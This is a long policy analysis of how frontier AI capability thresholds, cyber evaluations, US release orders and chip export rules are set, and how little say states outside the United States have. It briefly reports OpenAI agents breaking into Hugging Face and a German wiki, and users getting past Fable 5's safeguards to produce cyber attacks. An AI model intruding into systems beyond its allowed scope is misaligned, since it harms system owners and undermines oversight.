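# Who sets the rules for frontier AI: the part of states outside the United States in capability thresholds, testing standards and release controls

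## What is being decided, and what equal terms would mean

Frontier AI governance is the laws, company policies and government orders that determine when an AI model counts as dangerous, how to test it, and who may have the model or the chips that run it. American companies wrote the first of these rules, and American legislatures and agencies have written a large share of the rest. As a result, a bank in Jakarta or a ministry in Nairobi may get a new model, a restricted version of it or nothing at all, on terms that neither Indonesia nor Kenya helped to write.

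A partner state is one that Washington trusts with access to US models or chips. Every other state outside the United States is a non-partner state, including China, although China has its own frontier developers and its case often differs. A middle power is a state other than the United States or China that has real economic or diplomatic influence. It may be a partner or a non-partner state.

### The vocabulary of thresholds

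A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, so the models that qualify change over time. In *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo for the American think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) counted seven in May 2026: five from American companies, one from Mistral in France and one from DeepSeek in China. Sexton chose to include Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 but not its Claude Mythos Preview, which was announced on 7 April and opened only to selected organisations because of its ability to find and exploit software flaws.

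Lawmakers who want a measurable threshold have mostly used training compute, the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model, as a proxy for capability. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the European Union's. Sexton cites estimates that by June 2025 at least 30 models had passed the European threshold, but only a handful had passed the American one. Compute is easy to count but only loosely related to danger. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, concedes in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* that better algorithms can produce a high-risk model with less compute than expected, while a very large model may have only harmless abilities.

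A capability threshold is a defined level of dangerous ability at which a model triggers tests, safeguards or limits on release. G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, sets its biology threshold at the point where a model could help someone with only introductory experience of the subject develop a biological weapon.

A risk threshold sets a limit on the estimated likelihood and size of a harm, considered together. Aviation regulators, for example, set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour, which they can do because they have long records of how aircraft fail. Nobody has such records for frontier models, so most companies have settled on capability thresholds as a compromise.

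An evaluation standard is an agreed way of testing a model and interpreting the results. In February 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published points of consensus on automated evaluations, an early step towards such a standard. The network brings together safety institutes, meaning government bodies that test advanced AI models, whatever their official names. The US Departments of Commerce and State launched it in November 2024 under an earlier name.

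A release control is a rule or order that decides who may use a model, when and on what conditions. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic released Fable 5, a successor to Mythos with added safeguards, in June 2026, and within days the US Commerce Department ordered its suspension under an export-control directive, citing national security. An export licence is narrower than a release control. It is a government permit to send a controlled item, such as a chip or access to a model, to foreign users. Both are much less effective for an open-weight model, because anyone can download and run its trained parameters.

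### Who wrote the first thresholds

In September 2023 AI developers began to publish safety frameworks, policies in which each company names the dangerous abilities it will watch for and what it will do if it finds them. The practice spread through the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which sixteen companies signed at the summit in May 2024. Each company promised to publish a framework with thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable", and to define those thresholds with input from "trusted actors", including its home government "as appropriate". The home government is that of the country where the company has its headquarters.

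That definition affects which countries have a say. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), ministers presented the signatories as the most significant AI companies in the world. Four more companies have since joined, and all twenty have their headquarters in six countries: the United States, Canada, France, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and China. None is based in Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya or Kazakhstan, and the text gives those countries no opportunity to express their views.

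*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, lists twelve companies that had published such policies as of December 2025. Three have their headquarters outside the United States: Naver in South Korea, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Cohere in Canada. (Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company.) American companies dominate the list partly because many signatories elsewhere have not published the frameworks they promised. METR's index of the documents, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, shows six signatories with no framework, five of them from outside the United States: 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu in China, Mistral in France and the Technology Innovation Institute in the Emirates. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had covered only AI that runs on devices. So nine of the eleven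 American signatories had done what they promised, compared with three of the nine from elsewhere.

By the summer of 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies, had found no published framework at Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek, and had told Mistral to publish one. China does have a framework from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. The laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) assesses seven kinds of risk against "red lines", which mark intolerable levels, and "yellow lines", which give early warning. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) updated the assessment under the same title. METR's list covers companies, so it omits the laboratory. Including the laboratory would make the foreign share four of thirteen.

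These documents began as voluntary policies, and some now have legal force. Under SB 53, a large developer must write, publish and comply with a framework, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation. The California legislature required a threshold but let the company decide where to set it, so a regulator can end up enforcing a number that the company's own staff chose.

### Four choices between a worry and a rule

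To turn a concern such as "this model could help someone attack a hospital" into a binding rule, rule-writers must choose a harm, a level of ability, a test and a consequence. Evidence can inform all four choices but can't settle any of them alone, because each also depends on how much risk someone is willing to accept and on whose behalf.

One decision is which harms deserve a threshold. Most frameworks cover biological weapons, cyber attack and the automation of AI research, but they differ on what else to include. Google DeepMind includes harmful manipulation. Cohere covers malware, child sexual exploitation and illegal discrimination, but rejects radiological and nuclear risks because it considers the studies too immature. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks and found that most companies do not explain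 what they leave out. The newsletter AI Safety in China reports a finding by CAICT, a Chinese state research institute, that foreign tests stress frontier risks and malicious intent, while Chinese tests concentrate on compliance with domestic law and values. Research can establish whether a model is capable of causing each of these harms, but choosing which ones deserve a threshold is a matter of priorities. Kenya's finance ministry, for example, might well start with mass fraud, which Meta lists among its catastrophic outcomes.

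The level of ability is where the numbers ought to be, and mostly they are missing. xAI draws its line for misuse at more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. OpenAI counts a harm as severe when it kills or gravely injures people in the thousands, or causes economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. xAI's line looks far stricter, but that may be an illusion, since neither company attaches a probability to it. Suppose, with invented figures, that one developer accepts a one-in-ten chance each year of 100 deaths, and another a one-in-a-thousand chance of 5,000. The expected toll is ten deaths a year for the first developer and five for the second, although the second has tolerated the larger disaster. Stelling and colleagues found that no company states its tolerance as severity multiplied by probability, that none documents how it arrived at its tolerance, and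 that almost none sought outside guidance on it. (They work at SaferAI, which helped G42 to write its framework, and they graded what companies promise on paper, not what they do.)

The Frontier Model Forum, the frontier AI companies' own trade body, accepts that risk thresholds involve difficult normative trade-offs and need a multilateral discussion. People all over the world would bear the risk, but so far the discussion has taken place largely inside the companies.

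### One test, two lines, ten runs

A British case shows how much judgement goes into the choice of test, even though it looks like the most technical of the four choices. The AI Security Institute, the British safety institute, built a simulated corporate network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that the model completed the attack in 3 of 10 runs, the first model to do so. It averaged 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model. The institute then received a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the same model), and its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May, reports that this version completed the attack in 6 of 10 runs.

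Two natural thresholds a rule-maker could set on this test are "finishes at least once" and "finishes half the time".

| Version of Mythos Preview | Complete runs | 95% Wilson interval | "At least once" | "Half the time" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 3 of 10 | about 11 to 60% | crosses | does not cross |
| Later | 6 of 10 | about 31 to 83% | crosses | crosses |

The Wilson interval gives the range of true success rates that fit reasonably well with a small sample. For an observed rate p in n runs, its ends are

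(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence.

Both intervals contain 50%. A model whose true rate was 50% would finish three runs or fewer in about 17% of ten-run trials, and six or more in about 38%. So a regulator cannot tell from ten runs whether either version belongs above or below the second line. Narrowing the margin to about ten points either way would take around a hundred runs, and each run in the institute's trials could use up to 100 million tokens, the units of text that a model processes.

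Setting the threshold at "at least once" avoids that problem but makes the result depend on the number of runs. A model with a true success rate of 5% has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten runs and a 99% chance in a hundred. Whoever writes the standard therefore also has to fix the number of runs, and that choice can decide whether the same model passes or fails.

Other test settings matter as much. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended target. Scores were still rising when the token budget ran out. For a separate set of shorter tasks, the institute holds models to 2.5 million tokens and an 80% success rate. It acknowledges that the token cap understates what models can do, but keeps it so that results stay comparable from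 year to year. Results can also depend on which version is tested. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* attributes part of a public disagreement about the model to people having tested different versions. A rule applied to the name "Mythos Preview" after a single test would have treated the two versions alike. A government can also keep its test secret, as Washington does with a classified benchmark.

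The test is still useful. The later version did better, and in 3 of 10 attempts it also finished a second simulated network that no model had completed before. But we cannot use statistics to choose between the two lines. People who think one successful attack on a hospital is already too many will want "at least once", while those who think criminals need reliable tools can accept "half the time". The institute concluded that the earlier version could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network. States whose tax offices and clinics run on such systems had no part in the test, though they have more reason than Britain to insist on the lower line.

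### What happens when a model crosses the line

The last of the four choices is the consequence, which companies have guarded most carefully. OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before release for a model that reaches "High", and during development as well for one that reaches "Critical". Meta committed to stop development if it could not reduce a critical risk. METR found that nine of the twelve frameworks contained conditions for halting a release and eight contained conditions for halting development. The wording is often loose. Stelling and colleagues found phrases such as "may consider" attached to steps as serious as a pause, and often could not tell who in the company made the final decision. No framework had a usable numerical standard for the safeguards, such as the maximum success rate allowed for attempts to bypass them.

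Since then the promises have weakened. The Future of Life Institute reported in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had diluted or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally, some by making a pause depend on what competitors do. In *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Axios inferred that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a lasting replacement for it. A company can also change its rules quickly. METR's *Published company policies* shows that Anthropic released version 3.0 of its policy in February 2026 and has already reached version 3.4.

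Whether the safeguards work is a technical question. The rest of the decision requires weighing harms against each other. Withholding a model keeps it from attackers, but also from defenders who would use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems, and the two groups may be in different countries.

### Four levels of participation

A state can have a part in any of these choices at one of four levels:

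- **Being informed**: it learns of a rule or a test result after others have settled it.
- **Being consulted**: others ask for its view beforehand and remain free to ignore it.
- **Drafting**: its officials or experts write text that someone else will adopt or reject.
- **Deciding**: it can issue the rule itself, or the rule cannot pass without counting its vote or consent.

The Seoul commitments offer home governments consultation, and only "as appropriate". Independent experts appointed by the European Commission led the drafting of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, but they had no power to give the text legal effect, as the chairs recall in their statement on the Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The US Commerce Department's order to suspend Fable 5 was a decision.

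In the company frameworks, Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya and Kazakhstan are at the lowest level, where they are informed only in the sense that they can read the documents. Canada, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates have a claim to be consulted through the companies they host. China has the same claim on paper, through Zhipu and the two Chinese companies that signed later, but it has little practical value while those companies publish no thresholds to consult anyone about. Even the United States is only a consulted party under the Seoul text, and its power to decide comes from American law.

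A state's level of participation can differ from one choice to the next. Kenya could forbid the use of a model on its own territory, and would then be deciding a consequence at home, but it would still only be informed about the harm, the level of ability and the test. A state's power to refuse a model that others have released does not let it order the release of one that others have withheld.

Equal terms could therefore mean two things. The strict reading is that every state stands at the same level as the United States on each of the four choices. The more modest reading is only that no state should be bound by a judgement about acceptable risk that it had no chance to help draft. The modest reading has the advantage of separating measurement from judgement. States don't need to vote on whether a model finished six runs out of ten, but a laboratory in London has no better standing than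 a ministry in Jakarta to decide whether six is too many.

On either reading, a formal right is of little use without staff, access to models and money. The European Union has binding law on frontier models, but The Star's *Mistral developing new AI model for banks lacking Mythos access* (2026) reported in May that European institutions remained largely without access to Mythos. Arthur Mensch, who runs Mistral and has a commercial interest in the matter, told the French National Assembly that dependence on such a model for scanning military code would be irreparable. The British institute, which has an equivalent in few other countries, could report on two versions because it had access to both. It also had staff who could build the networks, and it had timed human experts on more than a third of its shorter tasks.

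States could spread that cost by accepting each other's results. AI Safety in China reports that Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai laboratory and chairs a Chinese standards group, called in March 2026 for work on mutual international recognition of evaluations. Mutual recognition would spare a small state the expense of repeating a test. But a state that only receives others' results is still merely being informed, unless it also helps choose the test and the threshold.

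## The American position: release is a national decision

In the American view, the decision to release a frontier model belongs to the company that built it and to the government whose laws bind that company. At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, President Donald Trump said, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI," and added that the United States would not allow it (News, *US opposes 'globalist regulation' of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China*, 2026). SI, for superintelligence, is his name for advanced AI. In the same speech he conceded that the technology has "some bad elements" that need careful management, so his objection is to an international body managing it. Five months earlier, his Commerce Department had cut off foreign access to two of the most capable models.

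### The case for keeping the decision in Washington

The main argument is that a government can order a laboratory on its own territory to withdraw a model, and can prosecute the company if it refuses. Foreign governments can't do that to a company in San Francisco, and an international body would first have to get its members to agree. In June the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with an order, and no committee of states could act that quickly. American voters will also hold their own government responsible if an American model helps someone shut down a power grid. Trump took this national role for granted in Executive Order 14409, where he wrote of "new national security considerations that require coordinated action across executive departments and agencies", meaning American ones.

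Secrecy is another reason. A good test of whether a model can attack computer networks is partly a collection of attacks that work. If the test became public, developers could train their models to pass it and criminals could learn from it. Each government that held a copy would be one more place to steal it from. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for American legislators, warns that gathering sensitive details about models in federal systems could make even those systems a target.

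Another argument for the American position is the country's lead in AI. In the order, Trump credits the lead partly to the fact that "we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". In Shenzhen, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*, he claimed that the technology was bringing "extraordinary prosperity and growth for people all around the globe". If that is right, other countries gain more from American progress than they would from a say over it. The lead is also short. An analysis in the National Law Review cites a US government finding from May 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, was about eight months behind the frontier. If American laboratories had to wait a year for an international agreement while their rivals carried on, they would lose the lead.

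But this last argument applies only to rules that slow American laboratories more than others. If every laboratory lost the same three months, the gap would not change. The disagreement is therefore about whether Chinese developers would obey a common rule and whether anyone could check. Those are questions for the talks between the United States and China that Xi Jinping called for at the same summit.

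### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA, the American electronic intelligence service) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, which protects civilian networks) to produce a test and a procedure within 60 days.

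A classified benchmarking process assesses models for "advanced cyber capabilities", and a model above a set threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models cross that threshold, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, defence officials. The agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The order does not mention sharing them with other governments.

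The procedure is a voluntary framework under which a developer can do three things:

- ask the government whether a model it is still building counts as covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose the trusted partners that will get early access.

Under the order, the 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, though press accounts often describe them as a preview before public release. The government therefore gets a covered model first, the trusted partners next, and everyone else at a time the order leaves open. A ministry in Nairobi is in the last group unless an American company and an American agency agree to move it up. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Politico, reported that under an earlier draft the government would have asked for up to 90 days.

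In the order, Trump told the Department of Homeland Security to help get security tools, including covered models where appropriate, to state and local authorities and to operators such as "rural hospitals, community banks, and local utilities". Hospitals and banks in Kenya or Indonesia need the same protection, but the order contains nothing comparable for them. They may benefit indirectly, because Trump also told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse that finds software flaws and distributes patches, and a patch for a widely used program protects its users abroad too.

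In this order the American government made all four choices needed to turn a concern into a rule. It chose cyber attack as the harm, so the order would not cover a model whose only danger was that it could help someone make a biological weapon. It left the NSA to set the threshold of ability and the test, and it made early government access the consequence. Any state could read the published order, but the threshold, which matters more, stayed secret, so states such as Brazil and Kazakhstan were not even informed of it.

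The NSA's role was a change from earlier practice, which relied on the American safety institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a civilian body in the Commerce Department. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, and Microsoft, Google and xAI had just agreed to give it early access to their models, according to Geo News' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access*. Microsoft signed a similar agreement with the British institute, so at least one partner state had its own arrangement with an American developer.

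Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the order took effect. Governments without access to the models lose most from such a pause, because published results may be all they have. The pause can't have been complete, though, because the National Law Review cites a CAISI judgement from July on GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model.

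The order is voluntary in a narrow legal sense. Section 3 cannot be read as authority for a mandatory licence to develop or release a model. Section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, including export control. The Congressional Research Service noted that a voluntary scheme could leave gaps if a major developer declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow or the review period was too short. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department showed how it could act outside the scheme.

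### The June orders on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The White House had already tried to limit who could use an Anthropic model. In the spring Anthropic was sharing Claude Mythos Preview with 50 organisations and planned to add another 70. DeepLearning.AI's *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reports that the White House opposed the plan, citing national security and doubting that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both its existing users and the government. The second objection concerned who should get priority in using the model, rather than the danger it posed.

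According to a legal analysis on Mondaq (2026), Anthropic gave the government a preview of its next model in early June and worked with officials to reduce the risks. It then released two versions, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the second of which has stronger safeguards and is for the public. The system card for both is dated 9 June.

On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an unpublished letter requiring it to get an export licence before making either model available to any foreign person anywhere in the world. Officials were reacting to reports that users could bypass Fable's safeguards and use it to produce cyber attacks. The department used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one named company without a public rule, as it had done before with the chipmaker Nvidia. Mondaq's analysis calls the Anthropic letter the first use of export controls to restrict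 foreign access to frontier models. Anthropic could not reliably tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone.

On 26 June a second letter exempted "certain trusted partners", which allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a limited set of vetted users again. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned with additional safeguards on 1 July, 19 days after the first letter. Mythos 5 did not return in the same way. According to Mondaq's analysis, the controls ended for both models, but later in July the National Law Review still described Mythos as limited to approved US institutions. These accounts can both be right if the licence requirement ended but a less formal restriction remained. Because the letters were unpublished, outsiders could not tell whether the department or Anthropic was keeping Mythos from foreign users. In either case,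 institutions in Britain and Japan had no more access than those in Kenya and Brazil.

The table sets out what a foreign government could do at each step.

| Step | What a foreign government could do | Level for a state such as Kenya |
|---|---|---|
| Early June: preview and release | Use Fable 5 like any other customer, or ask Anthropic for Mythos 5 | Informed |
| 12 June: licence requirement | Protest in Washington. Under American practice the exporter applies for the licence, so the next move was Anthropic's | Informed, through the company and the press |
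| 26 June: exception for trusted partners | Lobby for its institutions to count as trusted, without published criteria to argue from | Informed; consulted only if Washington chose to listen |
| 1 July: Fable 5 returns | Permit or forbid Fable 5 at home, but not obtain Mythos 5 | Deciding, on use at home only |

The episode supports the argument from jurisdiction in one respect. If Fable's safeguards really had failed, someone needed the power to withdraw the model at once, and only the US government had it. Other governments could at most have blocked the model on their own territory.

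The form of the order is harder to defend. The reported danger was that anyone could get past the safeguards, but the licence requirement applied only to foreign persons. If Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality, an American criminal would have kept access to Fable 5 while a hospital in São Paulo lost it. The administration could probably best answer that export law was the quickest tool it had, and that American police can reach an offender in Ohio more easily than one abroad. That explains why officials used export law, but it doesn't show that nationality is a good guide to risk.

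The next order could weigh more heavily on foreigners. While the models were off, Anthropic changed its privacy policy to let it collect data on users' citizenship and nationality, presumably to comply. With that data, a company could cut off only its foreign users. In June American businesses lost the models too and had good reason to press for their return, but they may not notice an order that affects only foreigners.

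Affected businesses can sue in American courts. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued over the directive, claiming that the loss of access for its Canadian teams had seriously harmed its business. But lawsuits are slow, and the controls ended within three weeks. The department could also revive a January 2025 rule requiring licences worldwide for the trained parameters of advanced closed models. According to the National Law Review, the rule is still in the federal regulations, although officials have said since May 2025 that they won't enforce it.

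### The preview of GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went through a similar process with less publicity. The administration reportedly asked OpenAI to stagger the release, starting with a small group of approved organisations while officials looked into security concerns. The National Law Review, also citing press reports, adds that OpenAI agreed to give the government the right to approve certain customers. Mondaq's analysis is cautious about the reports because few details are public.

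If they are accurate, this control went further than the June letters in one way. The Commerce Department had imposed a general rule on Anthropic and then made exceptions to it, whereas with GPT-5.6 Sol, officials could approve or reject individual customers before OpenAI served them. Officials also seem to have done this by request, which leaves a rejected customer with little to challenge in court. A bank in Jakarta that wanted the model early needed OpenAI's agreement and possibly Washington's. The Indonesian government could have supported the bank's request, but it had no right to a hearing or to an explanation if the request was refused.

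A staged preview is gentler than a ban, as the administration might point out. It lets some users start while testing continues, and OpenAI did not have to withdraw a working product from people who had built on it. But a preview is harder for foreign governments to respond to, because a foreign customer left out of one may not know whether the company or the government made the decision. When the department cut off Fable 5, by contrast, the whole world could see that something had happened.

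### Macron's objection

The most prominent foreign objection came from an allied leader, the French president, Emmanuel Macron. At a lunch with Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI during the G7 summit in June, he warned of the consequences if the United States "from one day to the next can turn off the switch". The National Law Review reports that he expected damage both to economies that build on American AI and to the American companies.

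Macron was talking about reliability, so he did not have to dispute that Fable 5 was dangerous or claim a French say over its safeguards. A hospital that builds its records system on a model, or a bank that uses one to watch for intrusions, needs to know that the model will still be available next week. The order of 12 June came without warning, and whether it was justified hardly matters to users who need that assurance.

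His second point, about the companies, can be roughly tested. Z.ai released the open-weight GLM-5.2 in mid-June, when Fable 5 was off the market or about to be. On 16 July Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 topped a major coding leaderboard, ahead of both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, and Moonshot promised to release its parameters within days. So foreign customers had alternatives. The National Law Review also puts the Chinese share of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models, at about 61% in mid-2026. That figure is weak evidence of the June order's effect, because Chinese models had been gaining users for a year and a half and OpenRouter's customers already shop around. The leaderboard result is better evidence for Macron. It also weakens the claim that only global rules would slow the leader, since Washington alone took two leading American models off the market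 in June, and its order did not touch the Chinese laboratories.

Washington has replied more through its actions than its statements. The exception of 26 June and the return of Fable 5 eased the immediate problem, but the administration kept the power to cut off access and made no public promise of notice before using it again. By November Trump was telling the APEC leaders that he would not allow any outside control. Publishing its reasons afterwards, or warning allied governments a few hours ahead, would have answered part of Macron's complaint. Neither step would have required Washington to promise to keep a dangerous product on sale for the convenience of foreign buyers, which a defender of the June order could fairly say no government would do.

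France is a partner state and a G7 member, and its president could raise the matter with Trump in person at a lunch. At most, France was consulted, and only after the department had acted. Kenya and Kazakhstan are not G7 members and had no such meeting.

### The framework nobody has published

The agencies' 60 days ended on 1 August. Two days later a White House official said the framework "was complete by the deadline" (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026), but the White House would not disclose its contents or who had seen it. Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) reports that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified, while the framework itself is unclassified but unpublished.

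Most of what outsiders know comes from people briefed at White House meetings. Axios' *Scoop* (4 August 2026) describes a covered model as one that is closed, has state-of-the-art abilities and poses a national security risk, with no clear definition of the last two. During the 30 days, the model is kept in a high-security environment that limits which staff can access it and logs in detail who does. Officials from several agencies take part in the review. They encouraged companies to submit models close to their public form, which makes sense because results can differ considerably between versions of one model.

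A month later the definition was no clearer. A source told Axios that in practice the government relies on companies to know when they are making a new frontier model (*Scoop*, 9 September 2026). According to the same article, companies received a draft of the framework and sent back changes. At a meeting in early August, officials showed them the final text but did not let them scan or photograph it, so the companies now work largely from memory.

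OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all reviewed a draft, so they took part in drafting if we apply the four levels to companies as well as states. America's allies were still waiting to see the result. The companies that Washington means to oversee had more influence on the text than any foreign government is known to have had, which is an odd consequence of an argument based on the responsibility of states.

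It remains unclear whether foreign governments can have any role under the framework. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) could not establish whether they might qualify as trusted partners. The European Union declined to comment and the British government did not respond. On 13 October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still an open question whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with other governments. If it does, it could cut off arrangements like Microsoft's with the British institute. India signed the November declaration of Pax Silica, an American-led group on AI supply chains, but that does not make it a trusted partner for models.

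Officials have good reason to hide the test questions, and perhaps the exact threshold. The case for hiding which officials review a model, or how an organisation qualifies as a trusted partner, looks much weaker, since knowing these things wouldn't help anyone attack a network. The administration itself does not treat every detail of testing as secret. Before the Shenzhen summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said American and Chinese officials would discuss ways of sharing methods for testing advanced systems, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

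The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the NSA both sets the standard and judges models by it, with no outside reviewer to catch mistakes. It recommends that federally funded research centres act as independent assessors, and that the government's standards institute publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. The assessors would all be American, so foreign states would still have no part in the tests. Published criteria might help them more, because a Brazilian operator could at least make its case if running a hospital network or an electricity grid were enough to qualify. However, the proposal does not guarantee that foreign applicants would be eligible.

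The framework also leaves out models that many non-partner states can get most easily. It covers only closed models and expressly places no restrictions on open ones after their release. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," the policy consultant Joseph Hoefer told Axios (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026), referring to Chinese open models. A developer in Nairobi can download such a model without any decision by the US government, and the framework does not provide for an American review of its dangers.

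The framework also has no process for companies to report publicly when an unreleased model causes harm. Axios pointed out this gap after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and a German wiki. European law requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators. A government elsewhere might learn the cause of a similar attack on its systems only if the company or Washington decided to tell it.

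### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and six American technology companies signed the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement on how the companies control their own models. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and the Musk company that now trades as SpaceX. Officials met them on 3 December to set dates, and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists what the White House announced. By 31 December each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will introduce controls, including some to keep models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum internal standards and will "aim" to have an independent committee of the board review compliance.

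These steps could matter a lot to people abroad, because a model is less likely to break into a foreign company's network during a test if the controls work. Unlike the June letters, the steps also don't distinguish between American and foreign users.

But the announced terms give no foreign government a role. The companies choose and pay their auditors, and the compliance reviews go to their own boards. Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026), a Brazilian report on the December meeting, adds that the companies will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum and that they stressed the need for standards for auditing internal safeguards. Foreign regulators may later find those standards useful, or companies may expect regulators to accept audits done to them. Brazil and India are informed only about what the White House and the companies choose to announce. Either country could require the audit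 findings as a condition of selling in its market, but only under its own law, because the Accord gives it no claim to them.

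## Chip licences and partner groups: how Washington sorts other countries

A new American rule on who may use advanced chips in other countries took effect on 19 November 2026, the day Trump told the APEC leaders that he would allow no outside control of AI. Chip controls act at an earlier stage than the June orders on Anthropic's models, which cut people off from models that already existed. A chip licence may determine whether a country can train a frontier model or run one in its own data centres.

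The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, issues licences for chip exports. Its rules also cover chips made abroad with American technology, so an Nvidia processor made in Taiwan remains subject to them after a Malaysian company installs it. BIS has used this power against China since October 2022. But Chinese companies can buy or rent chips in third countries, so BIS has come to rank those countries too.

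### The AI Diffusion Rule

The most complete ranking was the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, a week before it left office. It was never enforced. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) lists its three tiers. The first contained the United States and 18 allies and partners, including Britain, France, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The third contained Macau and 22 countries under American arms embargoes, including China, Russia, Iran and the Democratic Republic of Congo. The second contained every other country, including Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya and Kazakhstan.

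BIS set the cap for middle-tier countries in units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. Dividing a legal limit by 15,832 converts it to a number of H100s. The first three limits below come from the rule's text, as reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), and the last comes from the rule that replaced it in November 2026.

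| Limit | TPP | H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders without a licence, per buyer per year (2025) | 26.9 million | 1,699 |
| Middle-tier country, total for 2025 to 2027 (2025) | 790 million | 49,899 |
| The same, if its government gave Washington assurances (2025) | 1,580 million | 99,798 |
| Computing power for Chinese and other restricted companies before a licence is needed (2026) | 12 million | 758 |

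A country could have trained a large model within its cap, but only by pooling its chips. At 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, a reasonable assumption for a big training run, 50,000 H100s would take about two months to reach 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the California and New York laws. Meanwhile, the country's banks, hospitals and universities would have had to manage with small orders and the chips they already owned.

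A company could buy more chips than its country's cap allowed. According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a middle-tier company that met strict security requirements could apply to buy the equivalent of 320,000 chips over two years. Approved companies from the first tier had no overall limit, but could place at most 7% of their computing power in any one middle-tier country. Kenya's quickest way to get a large data centre would probably have been to host one owned by an American company.

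The rule also required a licence to export the weights (the trained parameters) of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and BIS would presume denial if the recipient was headquartered outside the first tier. Open-weight models were exempt. So were closed models trained with less computation than it would take to match the best open one. BIS extended this control to models trained abroad on chips under its jurisdiction. An Indian company that trained such a model in Mumbai would have needed American permission to copy it to its own data centre in Dubai, and BIS would probably have refused.

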